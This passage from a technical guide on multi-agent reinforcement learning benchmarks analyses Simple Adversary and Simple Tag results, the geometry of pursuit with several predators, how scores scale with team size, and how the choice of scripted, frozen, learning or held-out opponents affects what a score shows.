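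The team's reward has the same form as the defender's in Simple Push, but here the team cannot move the seeker by force. It can affect the seeker's distance from the target only through what its own positions reveal. If both team members head for the target, the seeker can follow them. If each goes to a different landmark, the seeker cannot identify the target from their final positions, and the team loses no reward because only the nearest member's distance counts. But if one member always hurries to the target while the other wanders to the second landmark, the seeker can learn to follow the one that hurries. The team therefore has to learn to hide which landmark is the target, which the seeker has to infer.

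The seeker observes 8 numbers, which give the relative positions of the two landmarks and the two team members. Each team member observes 10 because it also gets the relative position of the target. No agent observes its own velocity, which makes it hard for a policy without memory to brake, so some failures to reach a target result from poor steering.

Farama Foundation's *Simple Adversary*, the manual page for the current version, describes added settings that limit what each agent sees to its nearest neighbours or landmarks. It warns that these settings may make the task impossible, because team members cannot reliably cover all the landmarks if they cannot see them all.

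### The 2017 results and random guessing

Lowe and colleagues trained teams and seekers with their own method, MADDPG, and with the older DDPG. They tested all four pairings, with two landmarks and with four. A side succeeds if it gets within a small distance of the target. The figures, from 2017, are averages over 10 random seeds.

| Team | Seeker | Team success, 2 landmarks | Seeker success, 2 landmarks | Team success, 4 landmarks | Seeker success, 4 landmarks |
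|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 81.5% | 28.3% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 35.7% | 32.1% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 18.4% | 35.8% |

A seeker that picks a landmark at random and goes there finds the target in about 50% of episodes with two landmarks and about 25% with four, since an episode is long enough to reach a landmark from almost any starting position. This comparison assumes that success depends on a player's final position, which seems right because a team that needs several steps to reach the target could hardly be there in 94% of all frames.

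With two landmarks, only the MADDPG seeker playing against the DDPG team did better than guessing. That fits what Lowe and colleagues saw in these games, where one DDPG team member went straight for the target and the seeker followed it.

The other three seekers succeeded less than 50% of the time. Good hiding alone cannot explain this, because a competent seeker could ignore the team, guess, and be right half the time. A rate of 16.4% therefore points to a weakness in the seeker, which may have followed the wrong team member or failed to settle at any landmark.

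The maintained game penalizes the seeker by its distance from the target, but OpenAI's original code uses the square of that distance. If the two landmarks are 1 unit apart and the seeker has no clue which is the target, guessing gives an average squared distance of 0.5, while standing halfway always gives 0.25. Under the original reward, the uninformed seeker therefore does best by standing between the landmarks, where it gets a good return but almost never succeeds. With plain distance, both strategies give the same average penalty of 0.5. If the 2017 experiments used the reward in the released code, some of the seekers' low success rates may come from this hedging. Lowe and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a cooperative game, where agents that ignored a partner's messages moved to the middle of the landmarks.

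With four landmarks, hedging can improve the seeker's score even when the score is based on plain distance. If the landmarks form a square with sides of 1 unit, a seeker that picks a landmark at random ends up 0.85 units from the target on average, while one that stands in the centre is always 0.71 units away.

The strongest evidence for MADDPG comes from comparisons that keep the seeker's method the same and change the team's. With two landmarks, MADDPG seekers succeeded in 39.2% of episodes against MADDPG teams and 59.0% against DDPG teams, while DDPG seekers succeeded in 16.4% and 38.6%. With four landmarks, MADDPG teams again hid the target better against both kinds of seeker, though MADDPG seekers' success rates differed only slightly, at 28.3% against MADDPG teams and 32.1% against DDPG teams. If the seekers were hedging, the two-landmark figures overstate how well MADDPG teams hid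 the target.

The team's success rate is the share of episodes in which the team reached the target, according to the definition that goes with Lowe and colleagues' table. They describe the MADDPG team's 94% as the share in which it deceived the seeker by covering all the landmarks, but a team that ran straight to the target with the seeker close behind would also score well. A low rate reflects a failure to steer or coordinate, since the team always knows where the target is. With four landmarks, the DDPG team reached the target in only 18.4% of episodes against a DDPG seeker, which reached it in 35.8% without knowing which landmark it was.

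The difference between the two success rates, which Lowe and colleagues also report, mixes these effects. It is largest, at 75.8 points, for the MADDPG team against the DDPG seeker with two landmarks. Against the MADDPG seeker, a MADDPG team reached the target slightly more often, but the difference is only 55.2 points because that seeker also reached it more often.

To tell whether a seeker was fooled or was hedging, an experimenter needs to know where it ended up. The Farama Foundation code includes a function that returns extra data for this game, but the only seeker data it returns is the squared distance to the target. A seeker at the wrong landmark and one in the open can have the same value. For the team, the function returns the distance to every landmark, so an experimenter can check whether its members covered them all. Recording the seeker's distance to every landmark as well takes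 one more line of code and lets the experimenter measure how often the seeker committed to a landmark and how often it chose the right one.

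## Setting the number of players, their speed and the space

The number of predators, the speed ratio and the size of the area determine much of a chase's outcome before the policies learn anything. An experimenter can use simple geometry to make a first estimate of how much in advance.

### The directions a predator can cover

Take one predator and a faster prey that runs in a straight line. Let φ be the angle between the prey's path and the line from the prey to the predator. Set the prey's speed to 1, so that the predator's speed is the speed ratio r. The prey then moves sideways, across the line between them, at speed sin φ. To intercept it, the predator has to keep up with that sideways movement, and its own sideways speed cannot exceed r. It can therefore cut the prey off only if φ is less than 90° and sin φ is at most r. The predator covers every direction up to arcsin(r) on either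 side of the line:

covered angle = 2 arcsin(r)

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader*, call this the occupied angle and derive it from the circle of points that both players can reach at the same moment. The angle does not depend on distance, so a predator twice as far away covers the same angle but takes twice as long to make the catch.

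To leave the prey no free direction, n predators must block angles that add up to at least 360° and be spaced evenly enough around it to leave no gap. This is possible only if the prey is at most 1/sin(180°/n) times as fast as the predators.

| Predators | Total angle, prey 30% faster | Total angle, prey 100% faster | Fastest prey they can close in, relative to their own speed |
|---|---|---|---|
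| 3 | 302° | 180° | 1.15 |
| 4 | 402° | 240° | 1.41 |
| 6 | 603° | 360° | 2.00 |
| 9 | 905° | 540° | 2.92 |

In the standard game r, the ratio of predator speed to prey speed, is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Each predator covers about 100.6° of the prey's possible escape directions, so three cover at most 302° and leave at least 58° open. A fourth predator would close the gap. If the prey runs twice as fast as the predators, each predator covers 60°, so the team needs at least six, and six are enough only if they are spaced at exactly equal angles.

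Fang and colleagues simulated three predators at speed ratios above and below the threshold for three, which is about 0.87. At 0.9 the predators closed the ring after nine seconds and then caught the prey, but at 0.8 a gap always remained. The ratio in the standard game is lower than both, so a prey that plays well should often escape three predators, however well they have trained.

### What a faster prey did to the 2017 scores

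Lowe and colleagues tested two prey speeds, each with three predators and three landmarks. With MADDPG training both sides, the predators averaged 11.0 touches per episode when the prey was 30% faster than them, but only 0.202 when it was 100% faster. The total angle of escape directions that the three predators could together block fell from 302° to 180°. In the faster game, the average stayed below half a touch when the older DDPG method replaced MADDPG on either side.

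A score of 0.2 is close to the bottom of the scale. Even predators that never move touch the prey in about one episode in thirty. Methods of very different quality can score alike in such a game. Lowe and colleagues met the same difficulty when they compared single policies with ensembles, which are sets of policies from which one is drawn at random each episode. With four predators and one landmark, the averages ranged from 0.125 to 0.211 collisions per episode, so the comparison rests on differences of less than 0.1.

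### Contact distance, edges, momentum and time

The angle count treats the players as points, but Fang and colleagues cite a proof that a faster evader can avoid any number of slower pursuers if a pursuer must reach its exact position to catch it. The predators have a chance only because a touch counts at a distance, which in Simple Tag is 0.125 between centres.

Even a predator that stands still at distance d blocks the directions in which the prey would run into it, an angle of 2 arcsin(0.125/d). For a moving predator the two angles add up:

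covered angle = 2 arcsin(r) + 2 arcsin(0.125/d)

The table gives the total for three predators spaced evenly around the prey, all at the same distance.

| Distance from the prey | Total angle, prey 30% faster | Total angle, prey 100% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 302° | 180° |
| 1.04 (average starting distance) | 343° | 221° |
| 0.74 | 360° | 238° |
| 0.50 | 389° | 267° |
| 0.25 | 482° | 360° |

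In the standard game, the gap between the three predators closes once they are within about 0.74 of the prey, which is possible in an area 2 units wide. Against a prey twice as fast as they are, they would have to be within 0.25, and at full speed such a prey covers 0.2 in one step. If Lowe and colleagues used the sizes in the released code, this explains much of the collapse in their scores.

Covering every straight path at one moment does not guarantee a catch, because the prey can turn after the predators have committed themselves. Fang and colleagues prove that predators can always catch a prey that starts inside their ring if neighbours in the ring stay within 2r times the contact distance of each other, which is about 0.19 in Simple Tag. When three predators are that close together, any prey inside their triangle is already touching one. A ring of radius 0.5 would take 17 predators.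 Smaller teams may still succeed without this guarantee, since the condition is stricter than necessary.

In *Escape from an Orbiting Pursuer with a Nonzero Capture Radius*, Mora, Casbeer and colleagues (2023) study a single pursuer that circles the edge of a round area and is slower than the evader. An evader that can turn freely can always escape. For an evader that runs straight, they find that some catches are "touch-and-go", meaning the distance between the players shrinks to exactly the contact distance and then grows again.

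Simple Tag can miss a glancing contact because the engine checks for contact only at the end of each step. In the standard game, a predator and a prey running at each other at top speed get 0.23 closer per step. The contact zone is 0.25 across, so an off-centre pass may go uncounted. If the prey's speed is 2.0, they get 0.3 closer per step and can pass through each other without a recorded touch. Part of the drop from 11.0 touches to 0.202 may therefore come from the length of the time step.

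The edge of the area helps the predators, because a prey there has only 180° of penalty-free directions, which three well-placed predators can easily cover. But the prey can also leave the area for a few steps for only a small penalty.

Obstacles both hinder and protect the prey. One centred 0.5 from the prey blocks 60° of its escape directions, about as much as the gap that three predators leave open, but it also blocks any predator coming from that side. A paper therefore has to state the number and size of obstacles, as well as the number of players and their speed.

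The theory also lets players change direction instantly, whereas a Simple Tag player needs six or seven steps to reach top speed. Momentum hinders the predators, which must react to the prey, but it hinders the prey as well. Fang and colleagues tested their method with three small wheeled robots chasing a fourth that a person steered. The evader slowed whenever it turned, and the pursuers used those moments to catch it.

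Finally, an episode lasts only 25 steps, and surrounding a prey takes time. Fang and colleagues' simulated predators took nine seconds to close the ring, long enough for each to travel about 16 times the catching distance. A Simple Tag predator can travel about 18 times the contact distance in a whole episode, although it starts much closer to its prey relative to that distance. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), which tests agents that exchange messages over unreliable channels, suggests the 25-step limit as one reason why changes in channel quality made little difference to the results.

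### What a small game cannot contain

A game with one predator and one prey tests only pursuit and evasion. Two predators can cooperate, but surrounding the prey requires at least three, because the prey must be inside a polygon with a predator at each corner.

Patra, Surve and colleagues (2026) prove in *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* that three or more predators starting from such a position can keep the prey inside the polygon, whatever it does, if they are at least as fast as it is. If they are faster, they can also catch it within a time limit given in the proof. A learned team that catches a slower prey from this position has therefore done no more than a fixed rule can do without learning.

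Larger predator teams more often start an episode with part of their work already done. When starting positions are random, the prey begins inside the predators' polygon in about 8% of episodes with three predators, 15% with four, 28% with six and 40% with nine. These shares don't depend on the size of the area.

A coalition needs players who could have sided with someone else. Simple Tag has none, because its three predators share one reward and so have identical interests. Adding predators would not make coalitions possible unless they had separate rewards, so that each could gain by joining some teammates at the expense of others.

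With only one prey, the predators never have to choose which target to follow or whether to split up, and the prey cannot herd or act as a decoy. OpenAI's game of four predators and two prey is about the smallest in which these choices arise.

The rules of a game can make behaviour depend on the number of players. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a battle game in which two equal teams compete for resources. An agent is eliminated if more than two opponents collide with it at once, so no one can be eliminated when each team has only one or two players. In teams of up to 16, agents trained with their method quickly gathered into groups for protection, while agents trained with plain MADDPG stayed where they were and rarely fought.

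Herding can emerge without any reward for it. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, trained predators and prey in large groups and analysed the behaviour of 50 prey. A predator gained 1 for each collision with a prey, the prey lost 1, and movement carried a small penalty. In a world without edges, where a player who leaves on one side reappears on the other, the prey headed in the same direction and drew together when predators were present. Without predators, they still headed in the same direction but did not draw together. In a space with walls, the prey moved in a swirl.

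The prey headed for the boundary made up of points equally far from the two nearest predators. Mi and colleagues found this by placing an imaginary prey at many positions and recording how the policy would steer it. The prey settled on average about 0.05 from the boundary, compared with about 0.10 for three older hand-written models of flocking. At all four speed ratios tested, the prey returned to the boundary after the predators moved, though they strayed further and came back more slowly when the ratio was 2 to 1.

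Prey can gather on this boundary only if there is more than one predator and more than one prey. A benchmark with three predators and one prey therefore cannot show whether a method can produce this behaviour. The experiment does not establish how few prey would be enough.

### How the team's reward grows with its size

Suppose each of N predators in Simple Tag touches the prey for one frame. Each predator's contact gives every predator a reward of 10, so each receives 10N and the team total is 10N². The total is 90 for three predators, 360 for six and 810 for nine, although no predator has become any better at catching.

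Dividing the team total by 10N² gives contact frames per predator, which is a fairer way to compare teams of different sizes. This figure can still mislead when there is only one prey. At most four predators fit around it without overlapping, so most of a large team cannot touch it at the same time. Contact frames per predator may then fall even though the prey is under more pressure.

A published score is hard to interpret without this information. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, the best method's average reward per episode in Simple Tag is 134.7, with a spread of 89.9. That average would mean about 13.5 contact frames if it is one predator's return, and about 4.5 if it is the sum over three predators.

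Long and colleagues avoid the inflation by rescaling the scores at each team size to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled scores allow comparison between methods at one team size, but a score of 0.5 with both four and sixteen predators does not mean that the two teams hunt equally well.

### Why learning gets harder with more agents

Lowe and colleagues argue that the number of agents affects learning as well as scoring. Their argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which shift each policy after play towards the actions that earned reward. The gradient is the direction of change in the policy that raises the expected reward fastest.

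In their example, N agents each choose 0 or 1 once, with equal probability. The proof assumes that the agents earn 1 if all of them choose 1 and nothing otherwise. The method changes nothing after a play without a reward, so it moves in the right direction only when all the agents choose 1. The probability of that is 0.5ᴺ, which is 12.5% for three agents, 1.6% for six and 0.2% for nine. Out of 1,024 plays, three agents would learn from about 128 and nine agents from about two.

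The formal statement of the result uses a different reward, which the agents receive whenever they all choose the same number. The argument fails for that version because, at the starting point, the pull towards everybody choosing 1 exactly cancels the pull towards everybody choosing 0. The true gradient is therefore zero, so there is no correct direction to estimate.

Lowe and colleagues call the example "somewhat artificial", and it differs from a chase. It lasts one step, has no critic and gives a reward only if every agent chooses the right action. In Simple Tag, a single predator's touch earns a reward, so useful experience does not become exponentially rare as agents are added.

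A milder version of the problem remains, since each predator's reward includes its teammates' contacts. If the predators' contacts vary independently and by the same amount, a predator's own contacts account for a third of the variance in its reward in a team of three, but only a ninth in a team of nine. Each predator in the larger team then needs more experience to learn whether its own actions helped.

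A centralised critic helps by taking the other agents' actions into account, but its input grows with the number of agents. In Simple Tag with one prey and five discrete actions, a critic that receives every observation and action takes 82 numbers with three predators, 187 with six and 328 with nine. The input grows faster than linearly because each extra predator adds its own observation and lengthens every other agent's. Lowe and colleagues describe linear growth, which holds if the critic instead receives a compact description of the state.

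### Does the ranking of methods hold as the game grows?

Long and colleagues varied the number of players in a predator-prey game called Grassland. Wolves hunt sheep, which move twice as fast as the wolves and also collect grass. A sheep is out of the game once a wolf touches it, and each agent has its own reward. They started with 3 sheep and 2 wolves and doubled both numbers three times, to 24 sheep and 16 wolves.

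Long and colleagues' method, Evolutionary Population Curriculum (EPC), trains on the small game first and then enlarges the teams by copying trained agents. It keeps several versions of each team, mixes them, trains the mixtures further and carries forward the ones that do best in the larger game. They added this selection because the agents that do best in a small population do not necessarily adapt best to a large one. Training took 100,000 episodes in the first stage and 50,000 in each later one, and the competing methods trained for the same total number of episodes.

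Enlarging the teams in stages without selection did about as well as training from scratch with the same type of network when there were 6 sheep and 4 wolves, but it did clearly better with 12 and 8 and with 24 and 16. Evolutionary Population Curriculum (EPC), which adds selection, came first at every size. In the largest game, its sheep earned ten times as much reward as the best sheep trained without a curriculum. Testing only with 6 sheep and 4 wolves would have shown little benefit from growing the population in stages.

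Going from four wolves to eight also made it possible to surround a sheep. A wolf can block only 60° of the directions in which a sheep twice as fast can escape, so surrounding one takes at least six wolves. The gap between methods may have widened partly for this reason and partly because the observations were longer and there were more learners.

EPC also had an advantage in the test. Long and colleagues scored every method's sheep against EPC wolves and every method's wolves against EPC sheep. This gave all the methods the same opponents, but EPC had already selected its teams by how well they did against other EPC teams. Its lead might be smaller against opponents that EPC hadn't trained.

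Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020), in *FACMAC*, used a version of Simple Tag in which only the predators learn. They ran games with three, six and nine predators, with more prey in the larger games, and trained each method five times. FACMAC replaces MADDPG's single large critic with a factored one, which estimates a value for each agent and then combines these estimates into a value for the team.

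FACMAC beat MADDPG at every size, but MADDPG's failure was much clearer in the larger games, with six and nine predators. There, MADDPG's predators spent most of their time chasing each other, while FACMAC's chased the prey. The ranking of the FACMAC variants was less consistent. A variant that simply adds up the individual estimates scaled better than the standard version as the number of predators grew, but it did far worse in two simulated robot tasks, so its advantage in the chase doesn't hold for all large teams.

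Peng and colleagues also kept three predators and one prey but changed the reward, so that each predator's best action depended more strongly on what the others did. Both MADDPG and standard FACMAC failed to learn anything useful. A FACMAC variant with fewer restrictions on how it combines the estimates learned to catch the prey, although it had done no better than standard FACMAC in the original game. Changing the reward can therefore reverse a ranking even when the number of predators stays at three, so a test of team size should keep the reward rule fixed.

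Mean-field methods, which are meant only for very large groups, replace the many individual players around an agent with their average or distribution. Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, apply this idea to learning from recorded games and prove that the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. By that rule, the error is about 18 times larger with three agents than with a thousand. Their method gave the best return in most settings across three benchmarks, including a battle between teams. Its largest gains came with more than 1,000 agents or with poor recorded data, so a test with three predators would be a poor guide to its strengths.

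Having many agents is not enough to make the mean-field approximation work. Long and colleagues found little difference between an earlier mean-field method and MADDPG in Grassland. In their food-collection game, where up to 24 agents had to spread out over an equal number of food locations, the mean-field method did worse than MADDPG. Agents in that game had to take account of where all the others were, and an average over nearby players leaves that out.

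In both predator-prey studies, the leading method stayed first across team sizes, but the gaps between methods and the order of some variants changed. Both studies introduced a method designed to scale, so the researchers chose sizes that suited the comparison they wanted to make. A ranking from three predators and one prey is evidence about that size, so a claim about larger teams requires experiments at those sizes.

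### A procedure for choosing the settings

An experimenter can check how much a result depends on the set-up by varying the number of predators and the speed ratio separately, while keeping the rest of the game as similar as possible.

1. **Work out the angles first.** Calculate the predators' total covered angle for each planned combination, and choose some that fall below 360° and some that exceed it. Three, six and nine predators at prey speeds of 1.3 and 2.0 times their own give totals from 180° to 905°. With several prey, also calculate the angle for the number of predators per prey, since the team may split up.

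2. **Change acceleration together with top speed.** Friction in the standard engine limits a player's speed along one axis to 0.4 times its acceleration setting. Raising the prey's top speed to 2.0 and leaving its acceleration at 4.0 produces a prey that runs at 1.6 under the discrete actions. Five predators could then close it in, instead of the six that the intended speed requires. An acceleration of about 6.2 keeps the original proportion.

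3. **Hold density constant.** The standard game has four players in an area of 4 square units. Six predators and two prey need 8 square units, with coordinates from about −1.41 to 1.41, and nine predators and three prey need 12, from about −1.73 to 1.73. The starting positions and the edge penalty have to move outwards with the area, and the number of obstacles should rise from two to four and six. Nine predators in the original area would start on top of a given prey in about one episode in ten, against one in thirty for three.

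4. **Allow time to cross the larger area.** Keeping the same number of steps per crossing means about 35 steps for the middle game and 43 for the largest. Longer episodes give more chances for contact, so report contact frames per predator per step, along with the share of episodes with a catch.

5. **Run scripted chasers before training anything.** Predators that stand still give the floor. Predators that all run straight at the prey show what the game yields without coordination. The same chasers against a prey that stands still give a rough ceiling, close to the most contact that the starting distances allow. Peng and colleagues draw a scripted reference line of this kind in their results for the video game StarCraft II.

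6. **Add a script that surrounds the prey.** Fang and colleagues' rule is suitable because it needs only positions, which the predators observe. Each predator spends part of its speed running at the prey and part circling it towards the wider of the two gaps beside it. The more uneven the gaps, the more it circles, and when it is very near the prey or very far away it concentrates on running. If learned predators do no better than the straight chasers, the result is no evidence of coordination. If they beat those but not the surrounding script, they have learned less about teamwork than a short formula contains.

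7. **Train every method again at each setting.** A standard network cannot simply move from three predators to six, because the predator's observation grows from 16 numbers to 22 even with one prey. Report the ranking separately for each combination of team size and speed ratio. An average over all of them would hide a method that wins only when the predators can close the ring, and it would give the most weight to whichever games happen to produce the largest rewards.

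## Choosing the opponents: scripted, frozen or learning

Researchers have used the name "predator-prey" for games in which the prey never moves, moves at random, follows a script, plays a policy trained earlier and then frozen, or learns at the same time as the predators. Some also test policies against held-out opponents, which the policies never met in training. A predator team with a high score may have learned to search, to coordinate or to outplay an adapting rival, and a reader cannot tell which without knowing how the prey was controlled.

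### Why a fixed opponent ends the contest

Suppose the state of the game is s, the learner chooses action a and the opponent chooses action b. The next state s′ then has probability T(s′ | s, a, b), and the learner's reward is r(s, a, b). If the opponent follows a fixed policy o, which chooses b with probability o(b | s), the learner faces

T_o(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b o(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

r_o(s, a) = Σ_b o(b | s) r(s, a, b)

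Nothing on the left-hand side changes while the learner trains, so Stone and Veloso's remark that a random prey is part of the environment holds for any fixed opponent, however skilled. The learner has a one-player problem whose solution is a best response to o. A frozen prey may dodge skilfully, but it does not change how it dodges, however often it is caught.

When several predators share a reward and the prey's policy is fixed, the problem is purely cooperative. The predators still have to coordinate, which can be very hard, but the prey does not adapt to what they learn. Their score measures how well they do against this prey, and a team that exploits one weakness in it can score as high as a team that could catch any prey. The score is therefore not evidence about competition between learned policies.

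### Prey that stand still or move at random

*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid game in which five or seven predators look for one stationary prey. Each predator sees only the 3 × 3 block of cells around it and loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the prey. The game ends when all the predators have reached it, and the score is the number of steps.

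The predators' task is to search for the prey. On the largest map, five predators can see at most 45 of the 400 cells at once, so a predator that finds the prey has to tell the others. Huang and colleagues trained each predator to predict its teammates' movements and rewards as well as to act. Their predators needed 43.8 steps on that map, against 53.8 for the best older method. On a smaller map with obstacles, removing the movement prediction raised the average from 22.2 steps to 36.9. These are useful results about sharing information, but they would be the same if the predators were searching for a lost object instead of an opponent.

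A large game can also be trivial if the prey don't move. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests its method with 20 predators, 10 prey and 10 obstacles on an 8 × 8 grid. The paper gives no rule for how the prey move, and the prey's position has no time index in the reward formula, which suggests that the prey stay still. Each predator observes only its own position, so it cannot react to the prey and can only learn a good route from its starting cell.

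With the published coordinates, the predators have little to learn. Eight of the ten prey start in a cell next to a predator, and a ninth is two steps from one. If the prey stay put, the predators can catch all nine within two steps. The tenth, at (7, 5), has obstacles on three sides and the edge of the grid on the fourth, so no predator can reach it. Dai and colleagues' method did better than the two they compared it with, but the experiment only weakly supports their conclusion that the method scales to large multi-agent problems.

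A prey that moves at random is only slightly harder to catch than one that stays still. In Simple Tag, random pushes largely cancel out, so such a prey ends a 25-step episode about 0.6 units from its starting point on average, while one that runs in a straight line covers about 3 units. Random opponents are also poor training partners. In *SLICR*, Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) trained a prey against predator teams that included some random movers. They built a classifier to recognise the random movers, then discarded the experience gathered against them, on the grounds that it misled the learner.

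### Scripted and frozen prey

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* uses a scripted prey in Simple Tag that tries to escape by sampling 100 candidate positions and using a distance function to choose the best direction. Only the predators learn, and the paper describes the problem as fully collaborative. With perfect communication, its method came well ahead of MADDPG with full communication, which averaged a reward of 75.9 per episode, and plain MADDPG, which exchanges no messages and averaged 5.2.

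The comparison seems to show that communication helps predators corner this prey, but one figure casts doubt on it. The plain MADDPG predators send no messages, so channel quality should not affect them, yet they earned 71.2 instead of 5.2 when the channel was at its worst. Either something else changed between the two tests or the table contains an error. Each method also had only one training run.

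In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) trained two predators and one prey together in Simple Tag, froze the prey, and then trained new pairs of predators against it. In their method, each agent assumes the other players will act somewhat worse for it than they usually do, which is meant to make training steadier. Over five runs, their predators earned 36.7 on average (standard deviation 2.7), compared with 35.5 (4.9) for MAPPO, a widely used method with a centralised critic, and 30.2 (9.5) for MADDPG.

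The lead over MAPPO is smaller than the spread between runs, so the results better support the finding that training was steadier. Freezing the prey suits that question, because any difference between runs must then come from the predators. But all the runs used a prey from a single earlier training run, so the experiment cannot show whether the methods would rank the same against a different prey. It also tests little of the paper's theory, which concerns players with conflicting interests, because the two predators have the same reward. Zhang and Mazumdar count the game among "cooperative tasks".

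### What fixed opponents are good for

If every method faces the same fixed prey, a difference in score must come from the predators. That inference does not hold for Lowe and colleagues' best-known comparison of MADDPG with DDPG. A fixed opponent also lets different laboratories compare results, as the built-in takers did for soccer keepaway. It is the better choice for testing a claim about coordination, since a learning prey would add a second source of variation.

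Scores against a scripted or frozen prey are comparable across papers only if other laboratories can obtain the prey's code or weights. Stating that a scripted prey considers 100 candidate positions is not enough to reproduce it, because the result also depends on the distance function and on how far away the candidates may be. A frozen prey can be reproduced only from its file of network weights.

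Sharing an opponent also creates a risk. When many groups tune their methods against the same prey for several years, the methods that remain in use will be those that suit that prey. Littman's soccer experiment gave an extreme example, in which the policy that did best against the hand-written player never beat a trained challenger.

### Letting the other side learn

If the prey learns too, o changes during training, and so does the problem the predators face. Only a learning prey corrects its mistakes. Lowe and colleagues trained the agents in their games this way, as did Mi and colleagues in their study of herding. Some researchers also draw opponents from earlier versions of the policies so that the learners do not forget how to beat them.

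When both sides learn, a high predator score may mean strong predators or a prey that learned badly. This training therefore provides no fixed standard for measuring skill, and the experimenter still has to choose opponents for the final test.

### Many fixed opponents

Drawing each episode's opponent from a set can make a fixed test harder. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does this with one learning agent, using one set of fixed opponents for training and another for testing. The two sets can overlap, so the test opponents may not be new to the agent.

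If opponent o_k appears with probability p_k, the learner maximises

J(π) = Σ_k p_k J(π, o_k)

where J(π, o_k) is its expected return against that opponent. This is still a one-player problem, but one with a hidden fact in it, namely which opponent has turned up. A learner with memory can work that out from the opponent's behaviour and adjust. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced LIAM, a method that trains an agent to do this from its own observations alone. The paper leaves the case of several agents learning at once to future work.

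Because J is an average, a policy with a serious weakness can still score well. A prey that earns 80 against each of two predator teams and 0 against a third averages about 53, which is higher than the score of a prey that earns 50 against all three.

Doing well against many opponents can mean having a good response to each one or having a single policy that beats them all. Rafieioskouei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ship that tries to reach a harbour while a pirate tries to intercept it, and neither can see the other. For every plan the pirate might follow, some route is safe, but no single route is safe against every plan, because the pirate can wait on whichever route the ship takes. An agent may therefore be able to beat each opponent only after recognising which one it faces.

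Their prey faces three predators at a time, from a varied collection. Four of the predator strategies are scripts:

- chase the prey;
- follow a randomly chosen predator;
- approach the nearest other player;
- move in the direction of the largest difference in coordinates to another player.

The others are learned policies, some trained with extra rewards for intercepting the prey, approaching it from different sides or spreading out. The prey is unusual in that it gains when exactly one predator touches it, as in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, so a high score means frequent contact.

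The table gives the median number of single-predator contacts over ten training runs. A test has 100 episodes of 50 steps, so a prey can have at most 5,000 contacts.

| Prey | Size of the networks | Against predators from training | Against new predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates which predators it faces and adapts | 250,000 parameters | 2,765 | 2,749 |
| Uses one strategy for all predators | 111,000 parameters | 2,239 | 2,369 |

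The adapting prey did better in both tests, though its networks were also more than twice as large, which may explain part of the gap. It scored almost as well against new predators as against familiar ones, while the other prey scored 130 more against new ones. Unfamiliarity cannot have helped the other prey, so the new predators were probably easier to score against. The difference between scores against familiar and new opponents therefore depends on both how well the policy generalises and how hard the new opponents are, so the adapting prey's small loss is not clear evidence that it generalises well.

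How new the opponents are also matters. In one of Rafieioskouei and colleagues' two set-ups, the test predators include policies trained with another method and a style missing from training. In the other, the "unseen" teams are new combinations of strategies that the prey had already met. Ten strategies can form 220 different teams of three, so a team can be new to the prey even if each of its predators is familiar.

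### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a collection of games from DeepMind, is the most systematic test with held-out opponents. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). They call a game with its map and rules a substrate, and they call the policies under test the focal population. The other players, the background population, are policies that the designers trained beforehand and froze. A test scenario combines a substrate with a background population.

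The designers train most background players with reinforcement learning, often adding artificial rewards to bring out a particular behaviour, such as cooperating only with players who cooperate. Sometimes a short script gives a trained policy its goals. Benchmark users may train on the substrate however and for as long as they like, but not with the background players. During the test, the focal policies stop learning, although a policy with memory can still adjust within an episode.

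The basic score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the players under test. Background players' returns do not count. To put scenarios on a common scale, Leibo and colleagues also measured a player that acts at random and a specialist trained directly on the test scenario:

normalised score = (focal return − random return) / (specialist return − random return)

If random players earn 2, the specialist earns 12 and the focal players earn 9, the score is 0.7. Scaling returns this way removes much of the ambiguity in the table above, because easy opponents raise the specialist's return too. The specialist's return only estimates the best possible return, so a policy can score above 1.

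Leibo and colleagues tested standard training methods on more than 80 scenarios and found weaknesses that training returns had not revealed. This supports testing with unfamiliar agents in general, but their games did not include a predator-prey chase. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues added several in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022).

These chases are more complex than Simple Tag. Prey earn rewards by eating apples and acorns. Acorns are worth more but take a long time to eat, which leaves the prey exposed. Predators earn rewards by eating prey, and they run faster but tire sooner. A predator cannot eat a prey that has enough other prey nearby, so prey are safer in groups but face less competition for food alone.

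In some scenarios, the focal players are all the prey and face background predators, or all the predators and face background prey. These test one side against unfamiliar opponents. In others, a single focal predator hunts among background predators, or a single focal prey joins a background herd. The focal player then needs to work with unfamiliar players on its own side, so a low score may have little to do with its skill against the opposing side.

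The prey's return also depends on both how fast it finds food and how well it avoids predators, so measuring evasion requires a separate count of how often the predators ate the focal prey.

Held-out opponents are still fixed, so they show how a policy copes with unfamiliar opponents the designers chose, but they do not adapt to exploit its particular weaknesses. An experimenter who wants to know how badly a policy can lose has to train a new opponent against it.

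### Choosing an opponent and reading a paper that names none

The choice of opponent should follow from the claim the experimenter wants to make.

| Claim | Opponent | To publish with the score |
|---|---|---|
| The predators search well or share information well | A stationary or random prey | Map, field of view and starting positions |
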